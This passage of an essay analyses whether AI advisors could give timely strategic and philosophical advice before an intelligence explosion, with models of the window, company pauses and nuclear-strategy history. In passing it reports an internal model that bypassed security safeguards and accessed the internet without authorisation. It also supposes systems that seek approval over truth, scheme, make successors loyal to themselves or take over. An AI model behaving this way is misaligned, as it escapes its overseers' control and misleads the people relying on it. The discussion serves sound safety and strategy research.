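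He concedes that high-level strategy shares some of philosophy's handicaps, since there is little real-world feedback and people have to grade the answers. But he thinks it may be significantly easier, partly because the target is clearer. People who disagree about whether to sign a treaty can often agree on what would count as its failure, whereas philosophers disagree even about what would settle a question. He also thinks high-level strategy is continuous with lower-level strategy, such as planning a project, which developers can train more easily. This still assumes that skill at the lower levels will transfer, but the gap is smaller than the one between writing software and judging a treaty.

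Someone asked Dai what he would have AI systems work on if he had $1 billion to spend on their labour and no pause was possible. He said that if he had an AI that was very good at strategy, he could ask it what questions he should be asking, or what else he should do with the money. His answer gives a good reason to do some strategy early. How to divide AI labour between alignment, strategy and philosophy is itself a strategic question, and a bad answer could waste most of the labour. Working on that question would not take a large share of the labour, because decision-makers can read only a limited amount of advice.

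The advice Dai most hopes for is a warning against recursive self-improvement. Others had proposed that AI systems refuse to help make AI more capable, but Dai doubts this would work. The systems might not be good enough at strategy to see why they should refuse, just as many people don't refuse such work today, and a company could treat refusal as misalignment and train it away. He would rather have AI systems help people bring about a global pause, partly by argument and advice. However, a company that can train away refusals can probably train away warnings too, so his alternative requires at least some developers who want to hear them.

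In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Ben Goldhaber explains how such a warning might lead people to act together. He supposes that people trust AI advisors, and that the advisors deserve this trust because they use reliable methods for finding the truth and avoid deceiving themselves. He also supposes that the advisors share enough of these methods for them and the people who consult them to trust one another's reasoning. He argues that under these assumptions, the advisors would warn against an intelligence explosion if and only if it were dangerous, and humanity could coordinate around the warning.

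He describes two ways this could happen. In one, nearly everyone has a trustworthy advisor and learns that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would probably leave them worse off. Each person also realises that everyone else is getting similar advice, and this shared knowledge leads to widespread opposition that stops the race. In the other, governments consult advisors about a standoff in which each could sabotage the others' AI systems. Because each government understands the situation and knows that the others do too, they are less likely to blunder into a conflict and more likely to find a stable agreement.

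The shared methods matter most when each party would stop if it were sure that the others would. But some parties may want to continue even if everyone else stops. Suppose a leader values winning the race at 100, a joint pause at 60 and disaster at 0, and that an intelligence explosion has probability *r* of ending in disaster. If the leader's rivals pause, racing is worth 100(1 − *r*) to the leader, so the pause is better only when *r* is above 40 per cent. Even if every advisor agreed that *r* was 20 per cent, which most people would call extremely dangerous, this leader would still want to race, and a loyal advisor might recommend it. Goldhaber's conclusion therefore needs the further assumption that either those who control the race have enough to lose from it or everyone else can restrain them.

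Goldhaber doesn't claim that wise advisors would necessarily recommend a halt, and he opposes building them to push any particular policy, because then nobody would have reason to trust them. He also lists ways the plan could fail. People may be unable to confirm that the advice is good, or to tell honest advisors from products that only claim to be honest. Building trustworthy advisors might also take much longer than building clever ones. One commenter on Dai's proposal worries that attempts to train models not to assess the risks of more capable AI accurately will succeed, in which case the board would receive confident advice that omits those risks.

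Strategic skill also helps a misaligned system, as Dai acknowledges. Another commenter thinks the worst case would be a moderately misaligned system with enough strategic skill to work out how to make its successors loyal to itself. Some suggest building tools that improve the strategy of human groups instead of AI agents that are good strategists. This would probably reduce the danger, though a tool that can predict how a rival will react to a treaty already has much of the ability a strategic agent needs.

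Another objection, raised by a commenter, is that plenty of competent people already advise against building superintelligence now, but developers carry on. He thinks these people have enough insight but lack the power to coordinate the world. He expects AI systems to have more influence eventually, but thinks that in most futures where they successfully refuse to improve themselves, they can do so only because they have taken over.

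The companies' own statements lend this objection some support. Goldhaber has mentioned a recent post in which Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, raised the possibility that models will be wise enough not to attempt recursive self-improvement. He gave no title, but he probably meant *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, which Scientific American dates to 4 June 2026. Favaro and Clark imagine a future in which AI systems build their own successors. They suggest that the models might find new solutions to the alignment problem, or might be "sufficiently wise to halt development if not". They also describe the opposite outcome, in which today's rare misalignments grow from one generation to the next until people lose control. They present both only as possibilities, without evidence or probabilities, and say that what will happen to alignment is among the things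 they are least certain about.

Favaro and Clark write that an effective slowdown would probably be good, and that Anthropic expects it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The company already accepts much of the warning that Goldhaber hopes for, but it keeps building AI because it can't confirm that its rivals would stop. A practical way to verify that nobody is secretly training a new model might therefore help a great deal, whereas another warning would add little. Goldhaber expects advisors to help with the hardware and institutions that such verification requires. Some of the most valuable strategic work may thus be technical and fairly easy to test, which makes it a better candidate for early automation than the word "strategy" suggests.

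### Philosophy

Philosophy would help people decide what to do with the power that AI gives them. For example, it would help them work out which digital minds have moral standing or whose values should shape the distant future. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), MacAskill argued that the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good, should take on such problems, including the welfare and character of AI systems. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can.) In the discussion that followed, Dai said that at least one of the risks other than an AI takeover probably can't be reduced to an acceptable level without a long pause, perhaps of several decades.

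MacAskill also favours slowing the intelligence explosion, but he thinks people could do much without a long pause. They could do the tedious work of training AI and building scaffolding for these problems, so that AI makes progress on them months earlier. They could also make sure that somebody assigns AI to the problems and that the most important decision-makers listen to the results. He would also try to prevent the worst outcomes directly, for instance by getting people to agree that AI systems should obey the law, and by stopping anyone from developing partisan advisors that only reinforce their users' views.

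Dai fears that this could backfire badly because AI may learn to win people's approval instead of getting the answer right, a concern he also has about philosophy in general. He notes that researchers apparently run into a similar problem constantly when they use language models as judges in training. If it happened here, a bad theory of digital minds would come with convincing arguments, and the people who had asked for it would feel better informed. Dai also asks what should happen if leaders can't, or shouldn't, trust the results.

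Another participant in the discussion set out a case for handing philosophical questions entirely to AI, as one of several positions MacAskill might hold. The case assumes AI systems at least as good as the best human philosophers on familiar problems. On this view, there is no reason to expect such systems to make more mistakes than people on unfamiliar problems, and they would think much faster when time was short. The alternative is to leave the questions to whoever happens to be in charge, rather than to a panel of the best philosophers. The participant judged that Claude already reasoned better about philosophy, and started from better values, than the US president, Elon Musk or the general public.

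This comparison is fair within limits, as is Gooen's between AI strategists and real executives, and Carlsmith finds current systems decent at philosophy and better than most bright undergraduates. But these are impressions from people judging philosophical arguments, and Dai doubts that people do this well. The comparison is also a stronger argument for consulting AI than for deferring to it, because leaders make different mistakes from one another and are eventually replaced, whereas a single AI system that everyone deferred to would spread its mistakes everywhere at once. People who consult different systems may get different answers, and Dai wonders what answers Musk gets from Grok, his own company's model, when he asks it about philosophy.

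The participant suggested that part of the dispute depends on whether AI could simulate how people would reason under ideal conditions. If it could do this perfectly, people would lose nothing by handing the questions over to it. But somebody would have to specify the ideal conditions, and philosophers also disagree about those. A mistake in specifying them would be hard to notice afterwards, because the same flawed procedure would produce the standard for judging the result.

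Work on philosophy can often come later if work on strategy keeps options open. The board doesn't need a theory of consciousness to avoid promising digital minds permanent control of anything, or to avoid treating them in ways it would regret if they turned out to be conscious. It does need to know which of its choices would be hard to reverse, and AI could help look for those now. The philosophical work is more urgent when a decision will be permanent and nobody can delay it.

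This suggests giving the first large share of AI labour to empirical alignment research, which can absorb a lot of labour while still producing results that people can check. Strategy research should get a small share from the start, mostly for work on verification, early agreements and how to divide the remaining labour. That share should be considerably larger for someone who is already confident that near-human AI systems are aligned and who fears a human power grab more than an AI takeover. Anyone who suspects those systems of scheming should hesitate to take their strategic advice at all.

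## Models of how long the window lasts

Even an enormous supply of AI labour helps only if there is time to use it before the decision comes. The commenter who estimated how much alignment research a company could do in two months also expected a fairly slow takeoff, with six months to a year or more in which AI is very helpful for safety work, if people can elicit that help. Stuhlmüller of Elicit made a similar guess of 6 to 12 months. Neither offers a calculation. Both guesses depend on how much more capable AI has to become between giving good advice and forcing the decision, and on how fast it will improve.

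### The sweet spot

Carlsmith defines the window by levels of AI capability instead of dates. The fourth essay in his series describes a *sweet spot* for using AI to make AI safer. It begins where AI systems are capable enough to radically improve people's handling of the alignment problem, if people can elicit those capabilities. It ends where the systems could disempower humanity despite people's precautions. Better cybersecurity or monitoring for rogue AI would therefore raise the upper limit, and AI could help with both.

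Besides alignment research, the uses he has in mind include forecasting, advice that makes developers more cautious, and help negotiating and verifying agreements. Each use may have its own sweet spot. For example, AI might be able to help rival companies coordinate before it can do good alignment research, and it could become able to give the board sound advice earlier or later than either.

Carlsmith isn't sure that people will benefit much from a sweet spot. There may not be one, because AI may become dangerous by the time it becomes very useful, or even sooner (in the timing condition, *D* falls before *A*). AI may also improve so quickly that it passes through the sweet spot before anyone can do much with it (the window is shorter than *L*). Or the sweet spot may last long enough, but people may fail to elicit the abilities they need (*A* comes later than the models' underlying abilities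 would allow).

The risk of passing through too quickly comes from what he calls the AI capabilities feedback loop, the process behind an intelligence explosion. He hopes to counter it with an AI safety feedback loop. People would use AI they can already handle safely to improve alignment methods, risk assessment and their ability to restrain AI capabilities. They could then safely handle more capable AI, which would help them improve these further. The safety loop could succeed either by keeping pace with capabilities or by restraining them.

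Someone who debated the commenter on this denies that any safety loop compares with the capabilities loop. They see no reason to think AI will be as useful for safety research as for capabilities research, or that safety needs much less research, and they doubt that anyone can easily change the incentives. On this view, each advance in capabilities will probably widen the gap between capabilities and safety research, and safety research is most likely to narrow it if AI development pauses or stalls.

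The two loops differ in a way that supports the objection. A company can use a better model right away to build the next one, while the safety loop gets more capable AI only when the capabilities loop supplies it. Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that holding back AI progress would also stall the feedback in the safety loop. AI advice has the same weakness, since good advice about a treaty doesn't by itself produce a better advisor. But the work only has to be finished before the decision, even if it doesn't compound, so a fixed amount of research or advice could be enough if the problem is modest and the window is long. The objection is stronger if each generation of AI brings a new and harder problem.

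### The window in levels of capability

One can put the timing condition in the same terms. Suppose that a single number measures AI capability. Let *u* be the level at which an advisor becomes useful for a particular decision, *d* the level at which events force that decision, and *v* the speed at which AI improves. The window is then

*D* − *A* = (*d* − *u*)/*v*,

and the advice comes in time only if this is at least as long as *L*.

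A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It is a convenient measure because it has grown roughly exponentially. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Favaro and Clark later put the doubling time at roughly four months. The 89-day figure may be slightly too short, because in March METR corrected its method and lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent.

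Suppose the board's advisor becomes useful three doublings of the time horizon before the company has to decide whether to hand over its research. That is an eightfold increase, for instance from 4 hours to 32. The table compares the resulting window with two assumed adoption lags, 6 months for a company that is ready to use the advisor and 18 months for an institution that is not.

| Doubling time | Window | With a 6-month lag | With an 18-month lag |
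|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 9 months | 3 months to spare | 9 months too late |
| 4 months | 12 months | 6 months to spare | 6 months too late |
| 7 months | 21 months | 15 months to spare | 3 months to spare |

The slower institution gets its advice in time only if progress returns to the older trend. If the time horizon doubles every 89 days, the institution would need an advisor that becomes useful about six doublings before the decision, when the time horizon is only about one seventieth of what it will be at the decision.

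If slower AI progress raises the doubling time from 89 days to seven months throughout the window, the window lengthens from 9 months to 21, which is enough even for the slower institution. But if the useful level is one doubling above the decisive one, as it might be for advice about digital minds, the advisor arrives 89 days after the decision at the fast rate and seven months after it at the slow rate. A general slowdown cannot change the order in which AI reaches the two levels. Changing the order requires differential acceleration, which can lower *u* without lowering *d*. A slowdown could still help indirectly by giving people more time to work on differential acceleration.

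The effect of a slowdown on the window depends on its timing. A delay before AI reaches *u* postpones the advisor and the decision equally, so it doesn't change the window's length, though institutions could use the extra months to shorten their lag. Between *u* and *d*, each month of delay adds a month to the window. Carlsmith makes a similar case for saving restraint for the sweet spot if people can manage only a limited amount of it. He doesn't find the case decisive, because early attempts at restraint could give people practice in coordinating and may increase how much they can manage later. He is also sceptical of plans to race to the brink and then slow down.

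The time horizon is an imperfect measure, and nobody can tell from the chart how many doublings remain before a given decision. METR's tasks come mostly from software and have results that people can score, so they are closer to building than to understanding. A model's horizon could double without any improvement in its advice about a treaty. A success rate of 50 per cent is also of little use to a board that can't tell the good answers from the bad ones. METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and the best models had already reached about that level.

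A single capability line also can't show that developers reach each level at different times, as a commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out. If the board's company trails its rivals, one of them may force the decision while the company's own models are still well below *d*.

### Whether progress will speed up

The windows in the table are based on a steady pace and shrink if the doublings get shorter. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Three doublings then take seven months instead of 12, and all the later doublings, however many, fit into the eighth month. People who model takeoff try to work out whether automating AI research would shorten the doublings in a similar way.

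In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three kinds of explosion, each with its own feedback loop, and describe the software loop as the classic one. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden simulated a software explosion many times, drawing uncertain quantities at random from ranges they considered plausible. One of these quantities was how far software could improve before reaching its effective limits. The estimate came from asking various people how much more efficient AI could become than the human brain and having others review the answers.

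One side argued in the comments that efficiency might improve much further than the simulation allowed. In reply, the paper's side accepted that the true uncertainty was far wider, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. For the board, though, the limits on efficiency probably matter less than the pace just after AI takes over the research, because the decision to hand it over comes near the start.

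Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, bear more directly on that early pace. They are economists who ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of training compute stayed the same. Automating AI research doesn't guarantee this, because new ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. In the version of their model that they fit to data, progress accelerates by itself if

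(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1.

Each factor is an *elasticity*, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1 per cent. The model measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year, which makes the return to research about 1. The estimated effect of algorithms on capability is about 6.5. For the product of the three factors to exceed 1, the effect of capability on research effort has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

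In one round of the loop, tripling the efficiency of algorithms raises the index by about seven points on these figures. The loop sustains itself only if those seven points are enough to triple the amount of effective research, which requires roughly 15 per cent more research with each point.

Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on how much each point raises research productivity, so they make a rough estimate from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when nobody had clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, a figure Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. To reach the threshold, productivity would have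 had to rise nearly twelvefold over the same 16 points.

They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, although the effect of capability on research is probably growing. This conclusion is quite sensitive to the inputs. They cite an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch that algorithms improve tenfold a year. With that figure in the same formula and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent they estimate for recent models. With another estimate they cite, 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of the largest models, the threshold rises to about 18 per cent. The calculation is useful for showing what to measure, but the board can't rely on it to show that the threshold is still far away.

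AI companies' own figures suggest that AI is doing more of the work, but none of them measures how much faster research goes. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though engineers can merge more code without learning more. In Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, but that share may have been tiny to begin with. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

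Forecasters think acceleration is less likely than these figures might suggest. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because AI could become able to build its successor without making progress three times as fast. The METR participants might also give higher numbers today. If effective compute and the time horizon both grew three times as fast, the windows in the table would shrink to about 3, 4 and 7 months, and even a six-month lag would fit only into the longest.

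It also matters which abilities speed up. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which affect the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. It would probably occur in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics, while messier fields moved slowly.

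That would be bad for the timing condition, because narrow capabilities may determine when the board has to decide, while useful advice depends on broad ones. Suppose that at present rates a good advisor is 6 months away and the decision is 18 months away, which leaves a window of a year. If narrow progress becomes four times as fast and broad progress stays the same, the decision comes after four and a half months, six weeks before the advisor. But narrow progress could also speed up broad progress. AI systems working on benchmarks might, for instance, discover how to learn from far fewer examples, an ability Dai thinks AI lacks in fields with little data.

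Acceleration may also come in spurts. Suppose that training a model takes two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that step free, the total cost would only halve. Politics could also stop a spurt, as could shortages of good data or of computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The board would have plenty of time to take advice if a spurt stalled between *u* and *d*, but very little if it carried AI past *d*.

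*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) introduces a "recursive reproduction number", similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections. It compares how strongly AI improvements feed further improvements with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the number exceeds 1, small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. In this model, the number can exceed 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress can also be fast without the number exceeding 1. An institution that waits until it sees an acceleration before it starts testing advisors may therefore lose part of its window.

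### What extra time is worth

In the discussion with Dai about long pauses, MacAskill argued that the value of slowing down grows no faster than the logarithm of the time available. If he is right, stretching a software intelligence explosion from six months to a year is worth at least as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and it is much easier to achieve. He expects the value to level off even faster, because he thinks most research has diminishing returns and nobody can do better than solve a problem completely. He also thinks short pauses bring particular benefits because they make events less likely to surprise people.

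Dai replied that extra time can bring increasing returns when people have to solve several problems and failing at any one of them would lose most of the value of the future. He offered the function

*f*(*x*) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + *x*/10)

and compared it with its fourth power. One can read *f* as the chance of solving one problem after a pause of *x* years, and *f*⁴ as the chance of solving four such problems.

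| Length of pause | One problem, *f* | Four problems, *f*⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 10 years | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| 20 years | 0.875 | 0.59 |

The second decade adds half as much as the first when there is one problem, but slightly more than the first when there are four (27 percentage points versus 25). So Dai is right that diminishing returns on each problem don't imply diminishing returns overall.

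However, his example only modestly supports the idea that long pauses are worth disproportionately more. The curve for four problems bends upwards only until year ten, after which returns diminish. The example also assumes that the problems are independent. If better strategic judgment would help with all four, success on one would make success on the others more likely, and the true curve would lie closer to *f*.

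The two views differ most about short pauses. On Dai's curve, a pause of one or two years raises the chance of solving all four problems from about 6 per cent to 8 or 10 per cent. This is a large relative improvement, but failure remains by far the most likely result. On MacAskill's logarithmic curve, adding 18 months to a six-month explosion is worth as much as stretching a ten-year explosion to forty years.

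Dai gave other reasons to expect increasing returns. A long pause might allow time to develop technologies that enhance human intelligence, and each generation of enhanced people could work faster on the remaining problems. There might also be a threshold at which humanity understands enough to make a good decision about AI, such as pausing until the risk is acceptable. The last bit of progress before that threshold would be extremely valuable.

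Under the timing condition, advice on a single decision with a known adoption lag is timely only if the window is at least as long as the lag. Extending the window therefore helps only if it was shorter than the lag and the extension closes the gap. Now suppose the window is 9 months and the lag is equally likely to be 6 months or 18. Another six weeks would leave the chance of timely advice at 50 per cent, while another nine months would raise it to 100 per cent.

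In reality, decision-makers with different lags will face many decisions, and a short delay will probably bring a few of them inside the window. These gains add up if each bad decision does separate damage, in which case MacAskill's picture is roughly right. But if a single bad decision can ruin everything, the chances of getting each one right multiply, as in Dai's example, and a short delay that improves only some decisions may not be worth much by itself.

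### Whether anyone can buy time

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for "an extra year or two". He worries partly about how slowly institutions act. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree while an army cuts down his forest.

So far, company delays have added only weeks to the window. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he stressed that no security incident had prompted the delay. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the delay will last six weeks or more and that the company is using the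 time to move engineers from capabilities to safety and security. Dozens have already moved, and more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller-scale research continues, which Amodei acknowledges will make up for some of the delay.

OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and accessed the internet without authorisation. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused evaluations of these models, and that the company says the halt hurt it competitively.

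These cases show that a leading developer can stop for a while without a law or a treaty, even to its own disadvantage. But six weeks is only about half a doubling of the time horizon at the 89-day rate, and between 6 and 12 per cent of what Amodei has asked for. A pause lengthens the window if existing models can already advise the board well, because it postpones the decision while the advice stays available. If the board needs the next model for good advice, the pause delays the advice by six weeks too. And if a rival is about to force the decision, a pause at one company may not postpone it at all. Amodei thinks that only legislation can ensure wide compliance.

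Anthropic's other measure is smaller but better targeted. After training each model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei presents this as a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. If three such models appeared between *u* and *d*, the rule would add at most about six weeks to the window. The rule delays only capabilities research, so Anthropic could use the new model for alignment research or advice during the wait. This makes it a mild form of differential acceleration, similar to the month of safety-only use proposed in the January 2026 forecast.

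OpenAI's leaders have proposed a limit based on capability instead of time. It would restrict how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and would rise as safety methods improve. Yicai reports that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold. If the limit fell between *u* and *d*, the window would stay open until someone lifted the limit, so even an institution with an 18-month lag could catch up. A limit below *u* would also hold back the advisors. The proposal would work only if every leading developer observed the limit.

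Anthropic announced its delay only 11 days after listing its shares on the Nasdaq, which raised $81.3 billion. UA.News reports that Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on security by January. An extension while rivals keep training would be much better evidence that a company can gain time than the first six weeks of the delay were.

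## The historical case of nuclear strategy

Nuclear weapons are the nearest precedent for a technology that forces huge decisions before anyone has experience with it. The strategic thinking seems to have come far too late. The United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, but Albert Wohlstetter and Thomas Schelling, two of the most influential theorists of nuclear war, published their best-known work in 1959 and 1960. By then the country had about 18,000 warheads.

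The dates of particular ideas only partly support this reading. Some ideas came after the decisions they would have improved, but others came in time, and the people in charge rejected them or took years to act on them.

### From the Franck Report to the first treaties

In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union about controlling the atomic bomb before anyone had built one, but he failed to persuade them. Seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory made a fuller case for international control in June 1945. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy would protect the United States for a few years at most, because foreign scientists already knew the basic physics. It predicted that, without an international agreement, an arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration",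 and that other countries might then need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

The Franck Report predicted the politics of nuclear weapons much better than their engineering. It said that a bomb as powerful as 20,000 tons of TNT might be possible in ten years, but the first test explosion, five weeks later, was about that size.

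Franck and colleagues wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or barren island before representatives of the United Nations, because a surprise attack on Japan might destroy the trust that an agreement would need. Franck took their report to Washington on 12 June. But the Interim Committee, which advised the president on the bomb, had already concluded on 1 June that he should use it against Japan without warning (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Franck Report*, 2017), and it reaffirmed this view on 21 June (Wikipedia, *Franck Report*). According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and his advisers found the report's recommendations unpersuasive.

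The American government took up the idea of international control in 1946. In March a group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority should own the dangerous materials and plants. In June Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version to the United Nations, with punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union, which had sped up its own bomb programme after Hiroshima, rejected it.

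Also in 1946, Bernard Brodie's book *The Absolute Weapon* set out the basic idea of *deterrence*: armed forces should now aim mainly to prevent wars, by making sure that an attacker would suffer terrible retaliation. Officials accepted this quickly. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) traces the aim back at least to a presidential commission's report of January 1948. (RAND is a research organisation that then worked mainly for the US Air Force.)

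After the Soviet test, the US government had to decide whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, unanimously opposed a crash programme. Three months later, President Truman ordered the work to go ahead. The advice came in time to guide the decision, but it may have been wrong. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

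Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) explains how fear of a surprise attack can reinforce itself. In the book's example, a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar, and either may shoot only because he thinks the other is about to. Around the same time, Schelling and several others suggested a direct line between Washington and Moscow, but objections in both governments delayed it. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up the hotline.

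The treaties that first limited the two arsenals took longer. In the mid-1960s Glenn Kent, an Air Force general, led a Pentagon study of how far the United States could limit the damage from a nuclear attack. According to Kent's *Thinking About America's Defense*, the study's main conclusion was that offensive systems dominated the balance. This suggested that a rival could overcome an expensive missile defence by building more missiles, and that both sides might be better off without such defences. Soviet leaders were at first unwilling to give theirs up. In May 1972 the two countries agreed to limit missile defences and temporarily cap the number of missile launchers.

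| Insight | First stated | Adopted | Decided by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| The American monopoly will be short, and a race will follow without international control | 1944–45 | 1946, as American policy | The bombing of Japan and the Soviet crash programme |
| Nuclear forces should mainly deter war | 1946 | By 1948 | American bombs would stay until international controls worked |
| A crash programme for the hydrogen bomb is a mistake | October 1949 | Never | Nothing final: Truman decided in January 1950 |
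| The bomber force must be able to survive a first strike | 1953 | Late 1953 for overseas bases, about 1958 for some alert procedures | $3.5 billion for bases and a fleet of medium-range bombers |
| Rivals need a direct line in a crisis | About 1960 | June 1963 | Everything decided during the Cuban crisis |
| Offence has the advantage over missile defence | Mid-1960s | May 1972 | Thousands of missiles, some with several warheads each |

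In the last two rows, unlike the others, the lag depends on two governments. An air force can act on advice once its own leaders accept it, but a hotline or a treaty can't take effect until the slower government agrees. In the timing condition, *L* for an agreement is the longest lag among the parties that have to sign.

### Bombers on the ground

In May 1951 Charles Hitch, who ran RAND's economics division, asked Wohlstetter to study an Air Force question about how to base its bombers overseas. Wohlstetter had trained as a mathematical logician and was new to defence. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009), a sympathetic collection of his and his wife Roberta's writings, reports that he first thought the question was a routine logistics problem but changed his mind over a weekend.

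The Air Force planned to keep most of its bombers on about 30 bases in the United States and, when war began, to move them to about 70 bases overseas. The overseas bases were attractive because most of the bombers were B-47s, which could fly about 1,750 nautical miles to a target and back, while the American bases were at least 3,300 miles from the main Soviet targets. Congress had already set aside $3.5 billion for bases at home and abroad in the 1952 budget. But the overseas bases were also close enough to the Soviet Union for its bombers to attack them.

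Few people had thought hard about attacks on bomber bases because they expected the enemy to bomb cities. Brodie, too, expected cities rather than bombers to be the main target. He had written in 1946 that the power to fight back would depend on how far the armed forces could operate without the cities and their industries. Wohlstetter's team asked how many bombers would be left to strike with if the Soviet Union attacked their bases during the campaign.

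*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) compared four main ways to operate the bomber force: from advanced bases overseas, from other overseas bases, from the United States with refuelling in the air, and from the United States with brief refuelling stops overseas. For each, it estimated the cost of extending the bombers' range and supplying the bases, how many bombers Soviet fighters would shoot down, and how many the Soviet Union would destroy on the ground.

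Overseas operating bases did badly. Under the existing plan, the team expected most of the force to suffer serious damage on the ground. Extra defences would help, but the danger would grow as the Soviet Union acquired more and better weapons. Refuelling in the air kept the bombers much safer, but the same budget bought far less striking power. Ground refuelling did best because each bomber would spend very little time within easy reach of an attack. The Air Force could also use many of the overseas sites it had already planned.

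RAND issued the findings in March 1953, 22 months after Hitch's request. Many officers resisted them, and the team spent months giving briefings. By late 1953 the Air Force had accepted the main conclusion. The full report, published in April 1954, called the old plan the "formerly programmed" system.

Several things made this advice easier to accept than Franck's. The Air Force had asked the question, and in 1952 its chief of staff had asked RAND to hurry. Much of the answer depended on distances, costs and aircraft performance, which officers could check. Wohlstetter also resolved doubtful assumptions in favour of the existing plan, a method he later described in an essay reprinted by Zarate and Sokolski. If the plan still lost badly, its defenders couldn't blame the assumptions. This method lets people accept a conclusion without first settling every dispute, though it doesn't produce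 ground truth.

The solution soon became outdated. Two months before the full report came out, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the defences planned or recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against long-range missiles, which would arrive with almost no warning. In 1956 RAND found that well-planned surprise attacks could still prevent a sizable American counterattack. Official war games had produced more optimistic results, partly because they fixed the amount of warning in advance, whereas a real enemy would try to reduce it by flying around or under the radar. RAND recommended about fifty measures, including better warning, quicker take-off and shelters for aircraft. Together they would cost about 5 per cent of planned spending on the bomber force and its defence.

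One of these measures became known as *fail-safe*. On an ambiguous warning, bombers would take off and fly to a set point, then return unless they received a definite order to go on. A bomber sent up on a false alarm would therefore come home even if its radio broke, instead of going on to start a war. The Air Force had adopted the procedure by 1958, about two years after the recommendation.

This case is a limited success. The Air Force changed its plans before any attack came, but only after it had spent money on the old ones and bought a fleet that needed help to reach its targets. The debate also continued into 1960, when an Air Force general defended overseas bases in print and *On the Value of Overseas Bases* (Wohlstetter, 1960) addressed his arguments.

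### Late insight and unheeded insight

The claim that strategy came too late conflates two failures. An insight is late if nobody has it by the time of the decision (*A* falls after *D*). It is unheeded if somebody has it in time but the decision-makers don't act on it (*A* falls before *D*, but *A* + *L* doesn't).

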